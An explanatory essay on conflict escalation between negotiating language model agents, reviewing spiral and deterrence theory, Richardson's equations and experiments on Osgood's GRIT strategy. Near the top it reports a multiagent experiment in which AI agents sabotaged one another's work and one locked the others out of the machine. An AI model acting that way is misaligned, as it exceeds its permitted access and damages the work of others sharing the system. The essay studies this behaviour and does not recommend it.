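# Escalation between negotiating language model agents, and whether unilateral conciliation can be designed to stop it

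## What a conflict spiral is and what the theory predicts

A conflict spiral is a series of hostile acts in which each side responds to the other's last move with a harsher one. Psychologists and political scientists developed the idea to explain how a minor quarrel between people or states can grow into a feud or war that neither side intended. Companies now run language models as agents that bargain with other agents, compete with them for resources or work alongside them on the same computers, and their instructions sometimes conflict. Researchers do not yet know whether such agents spiral as people do, or whether one of them could stop a spiral by conceding first without giving the other side an easy advantage.

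Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a case in which three copies of one model worked on the same program, each told to rewrite it in a different programming language. None of them knew at first about the others. Each soon assumed that somebody was obstructing it on purpose, and began to protect its own version and sabotage the rival ones. Their methods grew more aggressive over runs of four hours. In many runs, one agent ended the conflict by locking the others out of the machine. In other runs, the agents recognised that they had received conflicting orders, apologised and agreed on a truce. Most of the theory is about two parties, but these three agents followed the same pattern, in which one side acts to protect its work and the other sees this as an attack and responds.

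### The basic terms

A language model agent is a language model that chooses actions or messages over many turns to pursue a goal someone has given it. *Social Conflict* (Pruitt, 2007) defines escalation as a party's use of heavier tactics than before, such as moving from a request to a demand or from an angry remark to a threat. In bargaining, a party also escalates when it demands more than it did earlier. Escalation is measured against the party's own past conduct, so an agent that opens with a threat and keeps repeating it is aggressive but has not escalated.

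In a conflict spiral, both sides escalate, each in reaction to the other. Escalation can also be one-sided. In Pruitt's example, the chair of a rambling meeting first suggests a return to the topic, then insists on it, then pounds the table, while the others carry on talking. An impasse is a negotiation that ends without agreement, and it can occur without escalation, as when two parties part politely because no deal suits them both. Escalation can also end in agreement, as when a bitter strike leads to a signed contract.

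Much of the research uses the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. In the payoffs below, the first player's points come first.

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First player defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists call the 5 the temptation, the 3 the reward, the 1 the punishment and the 0 the sucker's payoff. Defecting earns more whatever the other player does (5 against 3, or 1 against 0), so a selfish player defects in a single round, even though two defectors earn only 1 each and two cooperators would earn 3 each. In the repeated game, the same two players meet over many rounds and can reward or punish each other's earlier moves, so cooperating may earn a selfish player more. The best-known strategy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates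 first and then copies the other player's last move. Self-play is when two copies of the same model play each other.

A unilateral initiative is a conciliatory step that one side takes without waiting for the other to agree to match it. GRIT, the plan that the psychologist Charles Osgood published in 1962 for winding down the Cold War, is a series of small, announced steps of this kind, taken while keeping the ability to retaliate. The risk is that the other side exploits the initiative, taking the benefit while continuing to compete. Under the game's payoffs, a player stuck in mutual defection who cooperates for one round loses 1 point and gives the opponent 4 extra. The player gains 2 points in every later round if the gesture restores cooperation, but loses another point each time they repeat it to an opponent who never responds.

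### Three accounts of how conflicts get worse

Pruitt and Sung Hee Kim's textbook distinguishes three models of escalation, which a Carnegie Mellon University course handout, *Three Conflict Escalation Models* (2011), reduces to diagrams. In the contender-defender model, the contender wants something and presses the defender for it. The defender does not yield, so the contender uses increasingly heavy tactics until it wins or gives up. Causation runs one way, from the contender's ambition to the defender's resistance.

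In the conflict spiral model, heavier tactics by one side lead the other to use heavier tactics, which lead the first to escalate again. Pruitt illustrates it with a Kentucky coal mine where miners held 27 wildcat strikes between 1978 and 1980. Management fired strikers and took the union to court, and 115 miners spent a night in jail. The strikes continued, and bomb threats, sabotage and theft followed. Miners began to bring guns to work in their cars. Each side's actions gave the other a new grievance and therefore another reason to retaliate.

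The structural change model adds an intermediate step, in which heavy tactics change the party they are used against and those changes make it fight harder. Trust breaks down, and the party's aim shifts from getting its way to harming the other side. In groups, members enforce hostility on one another as a norm, militant leaders with a stake in the fight emerge, and neutral bystanders take sides. These changes tend to persist after the tactics that caused them have stopped.

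The three accounts have different implications for a party considering conciliation. Against a contender, a concession rewards the demand and may encourage another. In a plain spiral, either side can stop the escalation by not retaliating, because each hostile act is a response to the previous one. After structural change, a pause in hostile acts is not enough, because the hostility no longer depends on them. It is unclear how far the structural change account fits a language model agent, which has no militant wing and no reputation to defend at home. The nearest counterparts are probably the record of past injuries in the text the agent reads before each move, and any automated process it has left running that keeps interfering with the other side without a new decision.

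Pruitt notes that most escalation among people dies down fairly quickly. The conflicts that become intractable often involve what he calls one-sided vision, in which each party believes it is only defending itself against the other's aggression, so neither feels responsible for stopping. Research on people also indicates that groups escalate more readily than individuals, and unhappy couples retaliate more readily than happy ones.

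### When threats provoke and when they restrain

The political scientist Robert Jervis contrasted the spiral model with its main rival, the deterrence model. The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* describe how each leads to conflict. In the spiral model, one state punishes another in the belief that punishment will make it behave better. The target becomes angry or frightened and more belligerent, so the first state concludes that it was too mild and punishes harder. In the deterrence model, the first state's error is to make a concession. The other side infers that its threats worked and makes new demands, backed by new threats. When the first state finally stands firm, the other side no longer believes it and goes too far.

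The two models therefore disagree about whether conciliation stops a conflict or causes it. Jervis (1968) argued in *Hypotheses on Misperception* that the dispute between the two camps was fundamentally about the Soviet Union's intentions. He counted Osgood among the spiral theorists, who he said had little evidence for seeing the Soviet Union as a fearful, status-quo power. He also objected to treating all suspicion as a psychological failing, since someone who has reason to think an adversary is aggressive is being logical when they distrust its friendly gestures. This is a serious problem for GRIT, because its first steps have to persuade such a person.

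Jervis (1988) nevertheless judged, in *War and Misperception*, that on balance states overestimate the hostility of others more often than they underestimate it. Leaders who know their own motives are peaceful assume that everyone else knows it too, so they see a frightened reaction as unprovoked malice. Threats are also dramatic, while cooperative acts can pass almost unnoticed. For instance, American statesmen drew few conclusions from the Soviet signature on the Austrian State Treaty of 1955. If Jervis is right, conciliation can correct the more common error, provided that the other side notices the conciliation.

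But escalating reprisals do not prove that misperception is at work. Japan and the United States traded increasingly harsh measures through the 1930s, and Jervis holds that the exchange mostly revealed an incompatibility that existed from the start, since Japan would rather risk defeat than give up its dominance of China. Other MIT OpenCourseWare notes on spirals describe a related case, in which a state knows that its defences threaten its neighbour but sees no other way to be safe. Explaining its intentions then does little good. The three agents in Anthropic's experiment wrongly assumed malice, but they also had a real conflict, since the program could not be in three languages at once. A truce had to resolve both problems.

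Evidence from people and states does not settle whether the spiral model or the deterrence model is right. *Does Aggression Deter or Invite Reciprocal Behavior* reports two experiments with people that varied the cost of escalating. The deterrence predictions held when the cost was high or low, but failed when it was medium. In the low-cost case, the prediction was that aggression would fail to deter an aggressive partner. *What Is Escalation?* (Douglass, Gartzke and colleagues, 2024) coded who did what to whom in 475 international crises and estimated whether each kind of action tended to shorten or lengthen the crisis. It found support for neither model in its classic form. Length is a rough proxy for escalation, since a crisis can be short because one side attacked at once and won, but the result is evidence against any general rule that threats provoke or that threats restrain.

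### Richardson's equations

The oldest mathematical version of the spiral comes from Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War and began there to write down the causes of war as equations. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives them as follows, with x and y for the armaments of two countries:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

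dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left-hand side of each equation is the rate at which one country's arms grow. This rate rises with the other country's level of arms (the coefficients k and l), falls with the country's own level because arms are tiring and expensive (a and b), and includes a constant term for standing grievances (g and h). Smith notes that later writers have read x and y as hostility or friendliness instead of armaments, and the variables can equally stand for the harshness of two negotiators.

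Setting both rates to zero gives the levels at which the pair would come to rest. The first equation becomes x = (ky + g)/a, a straight line showing how harsh the first side eventually is for each level of harshness in the second. A line or curve of this kind is a reaction function. The two lines cross at

x = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl), y = (lg + ah)/(ab − kl).

The slopes determine whether the pair settles there. One extra unit of harshness from the first side eventually draws l/b units from the second, and these draw (l/b)(k/a) units from the first. If that product is below 1, each round of reactions is smaller than the last and the disturbance dies away. This condition is equivalent to ab > kl, which means that restraint outweighs reaction. If kl is larger than ab, each round is larger than the one before.

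Take a = b = 1 and g = h = 1, so that the two sides are alike and moderately aggrieved. With k = l = 0.9 the formulas give 1.9/0.19, and both sides settle at 10. With k = l = 1.1 hostility grows without limit. Starting from zero, the two cases develop like this:

| Time | Level of each side, k = l = 0.9 | Level of each side, k = l = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 3.9 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 17 |
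| 20 | 8.6 | 64 |
| 30 | 9.5 | 191 |

The two columns are hard to tell apart early on. If an experiment stops after a few turns, hostility may be rising in both cases, and the researchers can't tell which would have levelled off.

In this model, one side can lower harshness on both sides by acting alone, but the effect lasts only if it changes its policy permanently. With k = l still at 0.9, if the first side's grievance g falls to 0 and the other's stays at 1, the levels settle near 4.7 for the first side and 5.3 for the second. The second side's harshness nearly halves even though its grievance is unchanged, because it has less to react to. If the first side instead drops its harshness from 10 to 0 once and changes nothing else, the second side comes down to about 6, and then both drift back up to 10.

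When the pair is unstable, one side can stop the spiral by itself if it reacts less strongly to the other. If k = l = 1.1 and the first side alone lowers its k to 0.5, the product kl falls to 0.55, the pair becomes stable, and hostility settles at about 3.3 for the first side and 4.7 for the second. The first side then remains permanently the milder of the two. Dropping a grievance does not stop the spiral, because with k = l = 1.1 any positive level of hostility grows even if g is 0. A weaker reaction also fails if the opponent tends to escalate regardless of what the other side does. Bartos and Wehr (2002), in *Escalation and Deescalation*, gave one party such a tendency, which amounts to making the coefficient a negative. The stability condition then fails however weakly the other side reacts, and in their simulation the conciliatory party, which still reciprocated a little, escalated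 without end along with its opponent.

These predictions are calculated from Richardson's equations, and there is little evidence that real rivals follow them. Richardson himself claimed only that the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". He compared them with the combined defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. Florida State University's *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* shows that the fit was excellent, though based on only four data points. Smith reports that later attempts found limited evidence for stable equations of this type. India and Pakistan looked like the best case from 1962 to 1997, but the relation seems to have broken down after that. Smith says a deeper problem is that two countries that each arm for domestic reasons can produce the same curves as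 two that are reacting to each other.

### Two resting places and a threshold

Richardson's reaction functions are straight lines, which cross only once, so his model has at most one stable level of hostility. Many real conflicts appear to have two. A couple or a pair of neighbouring states can stay on decent terms for years, fall out over one incident, and then remain just as steadily hostile. Pruitt and Nowak (2014), in *Attractor landscapes and reaction functions in escalation and de-escalation*, account for this with S-shaped reaction functions. The curve is nearly flat at the bottom, because people let small slights pass, steep in the middle, and flatter again at the top, because a party already doing its worst has little to add.

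As a made-up example, suppose harshness runs from 0 to 10 and two sides take turns, each using the same rule. They answer anything below 4 with a 1 and anything above 6 with a 9, and between 4 and 6 the reply rises steadily from 1 to 9. Two sides at 1 stay there, as do two sides at 9. Two sides at 5 would also stay there, but any deviation would send them to 1 or 9, so 5 is the threshold between the calm state and the hostile one. An insult of 3 in the calm state gets a reply of 1, and both sides stay at 1 afterwards. An insult of 5.5 gets a reply of 7, which gets a 9, and both sides stay at 9 from then on.

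De-escalation has the same structure. Suppose that, from the hostile state, one side eases off from 9 to 7. The reply is still 9. If it eases off to 5.5, the reply is 7, which looks like progress, but the first side's own rule is to answer a 7 with a 9, so the pair returns to where it started. If it eases off to 4.5, the reply is 3, then 1, and the conflict is over. A conciliatory step works only if it carries the pair across the threshold, so the failure of a small step is poor evidence that a larger one would fail. A party using small steps must therefore be ready to take several in a row, even if the early ones achieve little or nothing and the other side can exploit it in the meantime.

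As an account of human behavior, the theory is still mostly a proposal. Pruitt and Nowak offered seven testable hypotheses, but wrote that suitable laboratory tasks did not yet exist and that only one study had used real-life measures.

### One mistake between two retaliators

A spiral can also start without a grievance. Tit-for-tat is vulnerable to noise, meaning errors that make a move differ from what the player intended or from what the other side sees. Suppose players A and B both follow tit-for-tat, and A defects by accident in round 2.

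| Round | A | B | Points for A | Points for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | cooperates | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | defects by mistake | cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | cooperates | defects | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | defects | cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | cooperates | defects | 0 | 5 |

In round 3, B punishes the defection of round 2, while A copies B's earlier cooperation. In round 4, A punishes B for round 3. They keep taking turns retaliating, and both average 2.5 points a round instead of the 3 they had been earning. Only another error ends the alternation. If the player whose turn it is to punish cooperates by mistake, mutual cooperation returns, but if the other player defects by mistake, both defect from then on and earn 1 each. When each player errs in one move out of a hundred, the first mistake comes after about 50 rounds on average, and the alternation lasts for about another 50. Over a very long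 match, the average falls to 2.25 points, the same as if both players chose their moves by tossing coins. Forgiving versions of the rule let some defections go unpunished to prevent this.

Bartos and Wehr make the same point with the Sicilian vendetta, in which each side keeps retaliating until somebody takes a first step toward reconciliation. But in the game, if two tit-for-tat players are stuck in mutual defection and one cooperates once before returning to copying, they fall into the alternation shown in the table. To restore mutual cooperation, one player must cooperate twice in a row, the second time even though the opponent has just defected.

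The echo repeats without growing because the game has only one kind of hostile move and tit-for-tat returns exactly what it received. With graded moves, the strength of the reply matters, much as in Richardson's condition. If the first blow has strength 10 and every reply is 90 per cent as strong as the blow before it, the tenth reply has a strength of about 3.5. If every reply is 110 per cent as strong, the tenth has a strength of about 26. The same growth occurs when two parties each mean to match the other exactly but perceive the other's blows as a tenth worse than they were. The misperceptions that Jervis catalogued can cause escalation in this way.

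### How to recognise a spiral

The theory implies four observable signs, none of which is sufficient alone. One is that each side becomes harsher in response to the other's harshness. Two sides can also become harsher together without responding to each other, as Smith's point about domestic causes shows. This problem is acute in self-play, where two copies of a model may make the same move at the same time because they reason alike. Anthropic saw this in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, in which the agents all settled on one strategy and all defected at once. A better test is to script one side's moves, vary them, and see whether the other side's next move changes in response.

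In a conflict spiral, hostility must also rise over the turns. Agents can echo each other's hostility without escalating, and an agent that is as hostile in the first turn as in the last has a harsh disposition but is not escalating. Detecting a rise in the hostility of individual moves requires a scale with more than two levels. In the plain prisoner's dilemma, each move is either cooperation or defection, so only the frequency of defection can increase.

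Another feature is persistence, meaning that the hostility outlasts its cause. An experimenter can test for it by provoking an agent once, or for a few turns, and then having the opponent behave well. In a stable Richardson pair, hostility fades back to its old level once the provocation ends. If it stays high, that suggests the pair has crossed a threshold or undergone one of the structural changes that Pruitt describes.

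Finally, each side attributes hostile intent to the other. Pruitt quotes Ronald Reagan, who denied that there was an arms race and said the Russians were racing while the Americans were only trying to keep up. Researchers can look for such attributions in language model agents' messages and written reasoning, though what a model writes about its motives may not be what determined its choice. The attribution is also sometimes correct. The opponent may have orders to win at the other's expense, in which case the conflict resembles Japan and the United States in 1941 more than a misunderstanding. Historians can seldom tell whether hostile intent was real or misperceived, even with the archives open. In an experiment, the researcher wrote both agents' instructions and can compare what each agent believed about the other with the other's actual goal.

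## Osgood's GRIT and its tests on people

Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, accepted the spiral account of the Cold War and reasoned that if each side answers the other's moves in kind, a conciliatory move should bring a conciliatory reply, and one side can begin the sequence alone. The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961) reports a talk in which he argued that the great powers were geared toward response, so the pattern behind the arms build-up also offered some hope of reversing it. He published the full plan the next year in his book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*.

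Osgood later explained GRIT in *Psycho-Social Dynamics and the Prospects for Mankind* (1983) by comparing it with deliberate escalation, in which a state raises the pressure until its enemy can bear no more risk. The state takes each step on its own initiative, each step provokes a reply, and the steps gradually get larger. GRIT shares these three features, but its steps reduce tension. The state starts with small steps and takes somewhat larger ones if the enemy responds.

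### The rules and what each is for

Osgood's rules vary slightly between versions. Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes six from the 1962 book, and the 1983 article gives ten.

In GRIT, the initiator first makes a general statement that it has changed its basic policy and now means to reduce tension. From then on, it cannot mix conciliation with threats. Osgood held that threats arouse aggressive impulses and promises arouse conciliatory ones, so each strategy destroys the credibility of the other. He wanted leaders to control a campaign of conciliation as tightly as they would a war, so that no stray hostile act contradicts it. This fits Richardson's equations, in which the effect of a single gesture fades and only a lasting change of policy keeps hostility down.

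The initiator then announces each step some time before taking it and identifies it as part of the policy. Advance notice makes the step less unsettling, and the label helps the opponent interpret it correctly. The process cannot begin with a large, hasty concession, because the opponent might see that as a loss of confidence and become more aggressive. The 1962 rules add that the opponent should be unable to predict the content or timing of a step before it is announced. The 1983 list omits this rule, but it may be worth keeping. Pruitt, Crocker and Hanes, in *Influence Strategies*, a review of research on reciprocity, suggest that unexpected acts stand out more, which would help if Jervis was right that cooperative acts often go unnoticed.

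The initiator carries out each announced step on schedule, whether or not the opponent has promised anything in return. Osgood considered this the best sign of sincerity. The initiator therefore has to judge the risk before the announcement, using the opponent's record, because withdrawing afterwards would damage its credibility.

Each announcement invites the opponent to reciprocate but does not specify how. An exact request would sound like a demand, and a demand implies a threat if the opponent refuses. Osgood also believed that nothing makes an opponent more conciliatory than choosing to reciprocate.

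The steps have to be unambiguous and easy to verify, since rivals are secretive and suspicious of each other. The initiator also keeps taking steps for a considerable period even if the opponent does nothing. Osgood compared this to steadily pounding a nail, where each blow is small but the pressure builds up. The threshold in Pruitt and Nowak's model is a reason to persist, provided that earlier steps stay in force so that later ones add to them. But the rule does not specify how many unanswered steps are enough, which an initiator needs to know if the opponent is simply taking advantage.

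Other rules limit the risk. If the opponent reciprocates, the next step can be larger. Otherwise, the steps stay at about the same level of risk. The initiator also varies the subject and place of its steps, so that it doesn't weaken itself too much in any one area or seem to be pressing the opponent on a single point. Pruitt and colleagues add that this variety makes a wish for cooperation the only plausible explanation for the steps. No step may remove the initiator's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack or to respond proportionately to conventional aggression. Osgood saw nuclear weapons as both a deterrent and a source of security that allowed a state to take small risks for peace.

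Suppose two haulage firms share a port and have been blocking each other's lorries. On Monday, one firm announces that it wants to end the dispute and that it will give up its claim to a disputed loading slot on Thursday. It adds that it would welcome some gesture in return. On Thursday it gives up the slot, although the rival has not replied. The next week it offers something of similar value in a different area, such as advance notice of its deliveries. It keeps its other slots and its lawyers throughout. If the rival seizes a second slot, the firm contests only that slot and carries on with its announced programme.

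The rival in this example can reciprocate, ignore the gesture, or use it to gain ground. Osgood's rules call for patience if the opponent ignores a step and a graded response if it attacks. In the prisoner's dilemma, ignoring a gesture and exploiting it are the same move, since a player who defects while the other cooperates takes 5 points and leaves the other with 0. Researchers who test GRIT in this game therefore have to decide how often the conciliator will punish a defection rather than tolerate it.

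### Experiments with programmed opponents

In the usual experiment, a person plays many rounds of a game against what seems to be another person but is really a sequence of moves or a rule that the experimenters chose beforehand. The experimenters assign people to different opponents and compare how often each group cooperates.

Work before the GRIT experiments had shown that unconditional cooperation does badly. Keiffer and Deutsch, in *The Effects of Strategy and Reward Structure on the Development of Cooperation*, recruited 192 people from Teachers College in New York and the actors' union to play six versions of the prisoner's dilemma. The programmed opponents always cooperated, always defected, or played tit-for-tat. Because the order in which people met the opponents affected their play, the researchers used only the first 30 rounds, which left six cases for each combination of game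 and opponent. People cooperated most with tit-for-tat in every version but one. The researchers also asked people to predict the opponent's next move and counted how often they defected when they expected cooperation. In five of the six versions, people did this most against the opponent that always cooperated and least against tit-for-tat. The exception was a version that presented the payoffs in a way that encouraged cooperation from the start, and constant cooperation worked best in that version.

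Svenn Lindskold, a psychologist at Ohio University, did much of the research on GRIT itself. In *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals*, Lindskold and Collins (1978) had 32 groups and 32 individuals each play 30 rounds against one of four opponents. The GRIT opponent made a general statement of intent, announced its particular choices and retaliated to some extent when exploited. Another opponent used announcements to deceive, a third played tit-for-tat without communicating, and the fourth cooperated half the time. GRIT produced more cooperation than any of the other strategies, from both groups and individuals. The result for groups is encouraging because they often escalate more readily than individuals.

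In the last ten rounds, all four opponents switched to cooperating every time, without announcements. By the end, people cooperated equally with all four, and GRIT's initial advantage had disappeared. People who had faced GRIT may have begun to cooperate less once nobody punished them for defecting, or people who had faced the other opponents may have begun to cooperate more once their opponents always cooperated.

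The advantage lasted longer in *Conciliation with Simultaneous or Sequential Interaction* (Lindskold, 1979), which tested 96 people, half of them women, over three blocks of ten rounds. The opponent cooperated half the time in the first block. In the second, it either continued to do so, as a control, or followed GRIT, announcing and carrying out a conciliatory strategy with some retaliation. In the third, it always cooperated. Lindskold also varied whether the person moved first, the opponent moved first, or both moved at once. A conciliator that moves first is the most exposed, because the other player sees its cooperation before deciding whether to exploit it. GRIT produced more cooperation than the control in all three move orders, and the difference persisted in the third block, after retaliation had stopped.

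The exposed move order is the most realistic part of this experiment, since a state or negotiator that makes the first concession normally has to wait for a response. The control condition is less informative. An opponent that cooperates half the time gives people little reason to cooperate, so GRIT could elicit more cooperation merely by being more cooperative or by communicating. Lindskold and Collins's comparison with silent tit-for-tat has a similar weakness, because only the GRIT opponent could explain itself.

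In *Response to Strategy and Communication in an Arms Race-Disarmament Dilemma* (1991), Brian Betz of Kent State University tested the effects of strategy and communication separately. Betz had 40 men and 40 women play against either GRIT or tit-for-tat, with or without communication. The game offered six levels of cooperation instead of two, which suits GRIT's graduated steps. GRIT drew more cooperation than tit-for-tat, and GRIT with communication drew the most. People also deceived the GRIT player less often when it communicated. However, they took advantage of GRIT more often than of tit-for-tat, and Betz concluded that the strategy might need changes to prevent this.

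In an experiment with 120 people playing the same kind of six-choice game, combining GRIT with tit-for-tat offered no advantage over GRIT alone.

Betz's comparison does not show which part of the communication matters. Pruitt and colleagues cite two studies by Lindskold and others (1981 and 1986) as evidence that one-sided initiatives work especially well when the initiator explains them as an effort to achieve mutual cooperation. That supports including Osgood's general statement of intent. The value of announcing each step is harder to judge in a laboratory game, because a player learns the opponent's move within moments. A government that sees foreign troops moving without notice may have to guess for days what they are doing.

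Pruitt and colleagues cite evidence that plain reciprocity is ineffective with people who only want to beat the other side, presumably because mutual cooperation does not interest them. GRIT might fail with them for the same reason. *Response of Cooperators and Competitors in a Simulated Arms-Race* (Stone, 1996) describes a test of GRIT with 40 people whom the researchers had classified as cooperators or competitors. Both groups responded cooperatively, with no difference between them. But everyone in the experiment faced GRIT, so it does not show how much of the competitors' cooperation was due to the strategy, and a sample of 40 could easily miss a moderate difference between the groups.

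### Conciliation without retaliation

One of the earlier experiments bears on whether a conciliator has to punish exploitation. Lindskold, Bennett and Wayner (1976), in *Retaliation level as a foundation for subsequent conciliation*, had 60 women play a modified prisoner's dilemma against a programmed opponent, which they could threaten with a ten-point penalty for not cooperating. When a player first carried out her threat, the opponent took 0, 5, 10 or 20 points from her in return. It then switched to sending promises to cooperate, all of which it kept.

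At first, the women who had received an equal penalty of 10 points cooperated more than those who had lost 5 or 20. This advantage then faded. The researchers suggested this was because the opponent kept cooperating even when a player exploited its promise. On this reading, a reputation for fair retaliation gets conciliation started, but cannot sustain it if the opponent doesn't retaliate when exploited.

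This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, because no version of the opponent punished exploitation during the promises. The opponent that had not retaliated in the earlier phase also did not do significantly worse than the one that had retaliated equally, which fits poorly with the idea that conciliation needs earlier toughness to work. In Lindskold's 1979 experiment, GRIT's advantage lasted through ten rounds without retaliation. People who have met retaliation alongside conciliation may expect the retaliation to return, at least for a while, but none of these experiments tested this either.

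The payoffs in the earlier table show why the amount of retaliation matters. Against an opponent that always cooperates, a player earns 5 points a round by defecting and only 3 by cooperating. If the opponent instead punishes each exploited gesture with one round of defection before making another gesture, a player who always defects earns 5 and 1 alternately. That averages 3, the same as they would earn by cooperating. The conciliator earns 0 and 1 alternately, an average of 0.5. One round of punishment therefore only removes the advantage of exploitation, and if the conciliator sometimes lets a defection pass, exploitation again earns more than cooperation. This may partly explain why people took advantage of Betz's GRIT player, although his game had six choices and different payoffs.

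The arithmetic suggests that the conciliator should be slower to forgive. Pruitt and colleagues describe an experiment by Bixenstine and Gaebelein in which the programmed player was slow both to retaliate and to forgive. It retaliated against the first defection 60 per cent of the time, the second 80 per cent and the third every time, and it returned to cooperation at the same rate. People cooperated with it more than with immediate tit-for-tat. When the player was slow to retaliate but quick to forgive, people learned to exploit it until it retaliated, cooperate once to restore its cooperation, and then exploit it again.

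Defense can make exploitation unprofitable without retaliation. Keiffer and Deutsch report that, in a related experiment by Deutsch and colleagues, people cooperated most with an opponent that neither punished nor rewarded hostile moves but, in effect, defended itself. This works only if the game offers a defensive move. In the plain prisoner's dilemma, the only way to avoid losing to a defector is to defect, which also hurts the other player.

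### Strength, cost and the size of the steps

According to Pruitt and colleagues, people cooperate with someone when they believe three things: that the other person will return their cooperation, that the other person will not cooperate unless they do, and that the other person's cooperation is worth having. GRIT encourages the first belief through announcements and kept promises, and the second through retained strength and retaliation. It does not directly produce the third, so it depends on an opponent that already wants what the initiator can offer.

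This account fits the evidence on power. In several experiments, people reciprocated one-sided initiatives most when the initiator was stronger than they were, less when it was equal, and least when it was weaker. They may have thought that a strong party must be sincere because it has no need to ingratiate itself, or known that they could not exploit it. Both explanations support Osgood's rule about keeping the ability to retaliate. They also imply that GRIT is least useful to the weaker side, which may have the most reason to want the conflict to end.

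The evidence on how much a conciliatory act should sacrifice is harder to reconcile with GRIT. Komorita (1973), in *Concession-Making and Conflict Resolution*, paired male undergraduates with a programmed opponent and varied how much the opponent gave up in its conciliatory acts. The results suggested that acts involving a greater sacrifice communicate cooperative intent better. Osgood wanted the early steps to be small enough to be safe, but a step that risks almost nothing is weak evidence of cooperative intent. He proposed taking many such steps. Their small losses can add up to a sacrifice large enough to signal intent, but the initiator has to keep accepting losses before it knows whether the other side is convinced.

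Patchen (1987), in *Strategies for Eliciting Cooperation from an Adversary*, reviewed laboratory experiments, computer simulations and studies of relations between states. In both the laboratory and the international studies, general reciprocity usually worked, provided that one side used unilateral initiatives to break out of mutual competition. This supports the basic idea of GRIT more than its details. Pruitt and colleagues thought that several of the details (a sustained series of steps, variety, explicit invitations, and the combination of reward with retaliation) made sense, but that the research evidence for them was "not substantial".

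The experiments also differ from real conflicts. A program played the conciliator every time, so none tested whether a person could keep to the rules while losing points and being exploited. The subjects were mostly students, and the stakes were low, with Keiffer and Deutsch's players typically taking home about $2.50. Matches usually lasted about 30 rounds, and the subjects had no allies to reassure or voters to answer to.

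Most of the experiments also didn't begin with a real feud. In Lindskold's 1979 design, people spent ten rounds with an opponent that cooperated half the time, which is frustrating but hardly an escalating conflict. Lindskold, Betz and Walters (1986), in *Transforming Competitive or Cooperative Climates*, used harsher openings in the first of two studies, which had 200 people in total. Their programmed opponent ignored the player's moves for a long time, never cooperated, responded faster to competition than to cooperation, or used threats to force cooperation that it then exploited. It tried to change the relationship only afterwards. The history can affect how people respond to conciliation. In Komorita's experiment, a long stalemate beforehand seemed to help with competitive people but not with cooperative ones.

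### Kennedy, Khrushchev and other historical cases

The best-known historical case is the thaw of 1963. In a speech at American University on June 10, President Kennedy praised Soviet achievements and announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere unless another country resumed. Five days later, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, welcomed the speech and said he had halted production of strategic bombers. The two sides agreed on a hotline within ten days of the speech and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests that summer. Osgood called the episode a real-world test of his strategy. He said each side had reciprocated most of the other's initiatives in rough proportion, and attitudes had warmed in both countries.

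The sequence resembles GRIT in its public statement of intent, its limited and conditional first step, and its increasing exchange of gestures. But it is doubtful that Kennedy was following such a plan. According to Clinton St. Quarterly, his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, said he had not heard of GRIT until long afterwards and that Kennedy had no further initiatives in mind beyond the speech. The episode is still evidence that conciliation can work, since a single gesture led to more, but it does not test a policy of continuing to make gestures without a reply, because Kennedy did not have to wait for one.

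It is also unclear how far the first step was unilateral. Kriesberg (1984), in *Social theory and the de-escalation of international conflict*, reports that Khrushchev had indicated privately before Kennedy's speech that he was interested in a test-ban agreement and wanted an initiating gesture. Other pressures also favoured a treaty. The Soviet Union had broken with China, which made an agreement with the West easier and also useful for putting pressure on Beijing. People in many places were protesting against radioactive fallout, and Soviet and Western scientists had been discussing the technical problems informally for years. The Cuban missile crisis of the previous autumn had also shown both governments how dangerous continued conflict might be.

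Kriesberg cites data that cast some doubt on the claim that the Soviet Union reciprocated proportionately. Edward Azar and colleagues coded the actions of states toward one another as cooperative or hostile. In 1963 and 1964, American actions toward the Soviet Union were more cooperative than hostile overall, but Soviet actions toward the United States were not. These yearly totals are a crude measure of the thaw, since those for 1963 include the months before the June speech.

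The thaw lost momentum by the autumn, although the Soviet Union had not exploited it. Amitai Etzioni, the sociologist who wrote *The Kennedy Experiment*, attributed the slowdown to the American side. In passages quoted by Clinton St. Quarterly, he says that the administration thought Western hopes were getting out of hand, that West Germany objected, and that an election was approaching. The Soviet Union had also begun to offer its own initiatives, which Washington had to reciprocate or spoil the mood. The initiator was uncomfortable with how much its opponent offered, whereas Osgood's rules mostly protect an initiator whose opponent gives too little.

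Osgood also mentioned the Berlin crisis of the early 1960s, when American and Soviet tanks stood almost "snout-to-snout" and then pulled back by stages, each side matching the other. This is a clear case of graduated reciprocation, but it was brief and involved a single street confrontation. He acknowledged that most such episodes had been isolated and tentative and did not reflect any real change in strategy.

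Another frequent example is the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat's visit to Jerusalem in November 1977, which led to a peace treaty with Israel in March 1979. The visit was credible because it was public, could not be undone, and damaged Sadat's standing at home and in the Arab world. But it was a single large step, whereas GRIT prescribes a series of small ones, so it is better evidence for costly signals than for gradualism. Kriesberg adds that Sadat also had strategic reasons for going. He believed that the United States was crucial to getting what he wanted from Israel, and he feared that a planned conference in Geneva would bring the Soviet Union back into the talks and give the most hostile Arab governments a veto.

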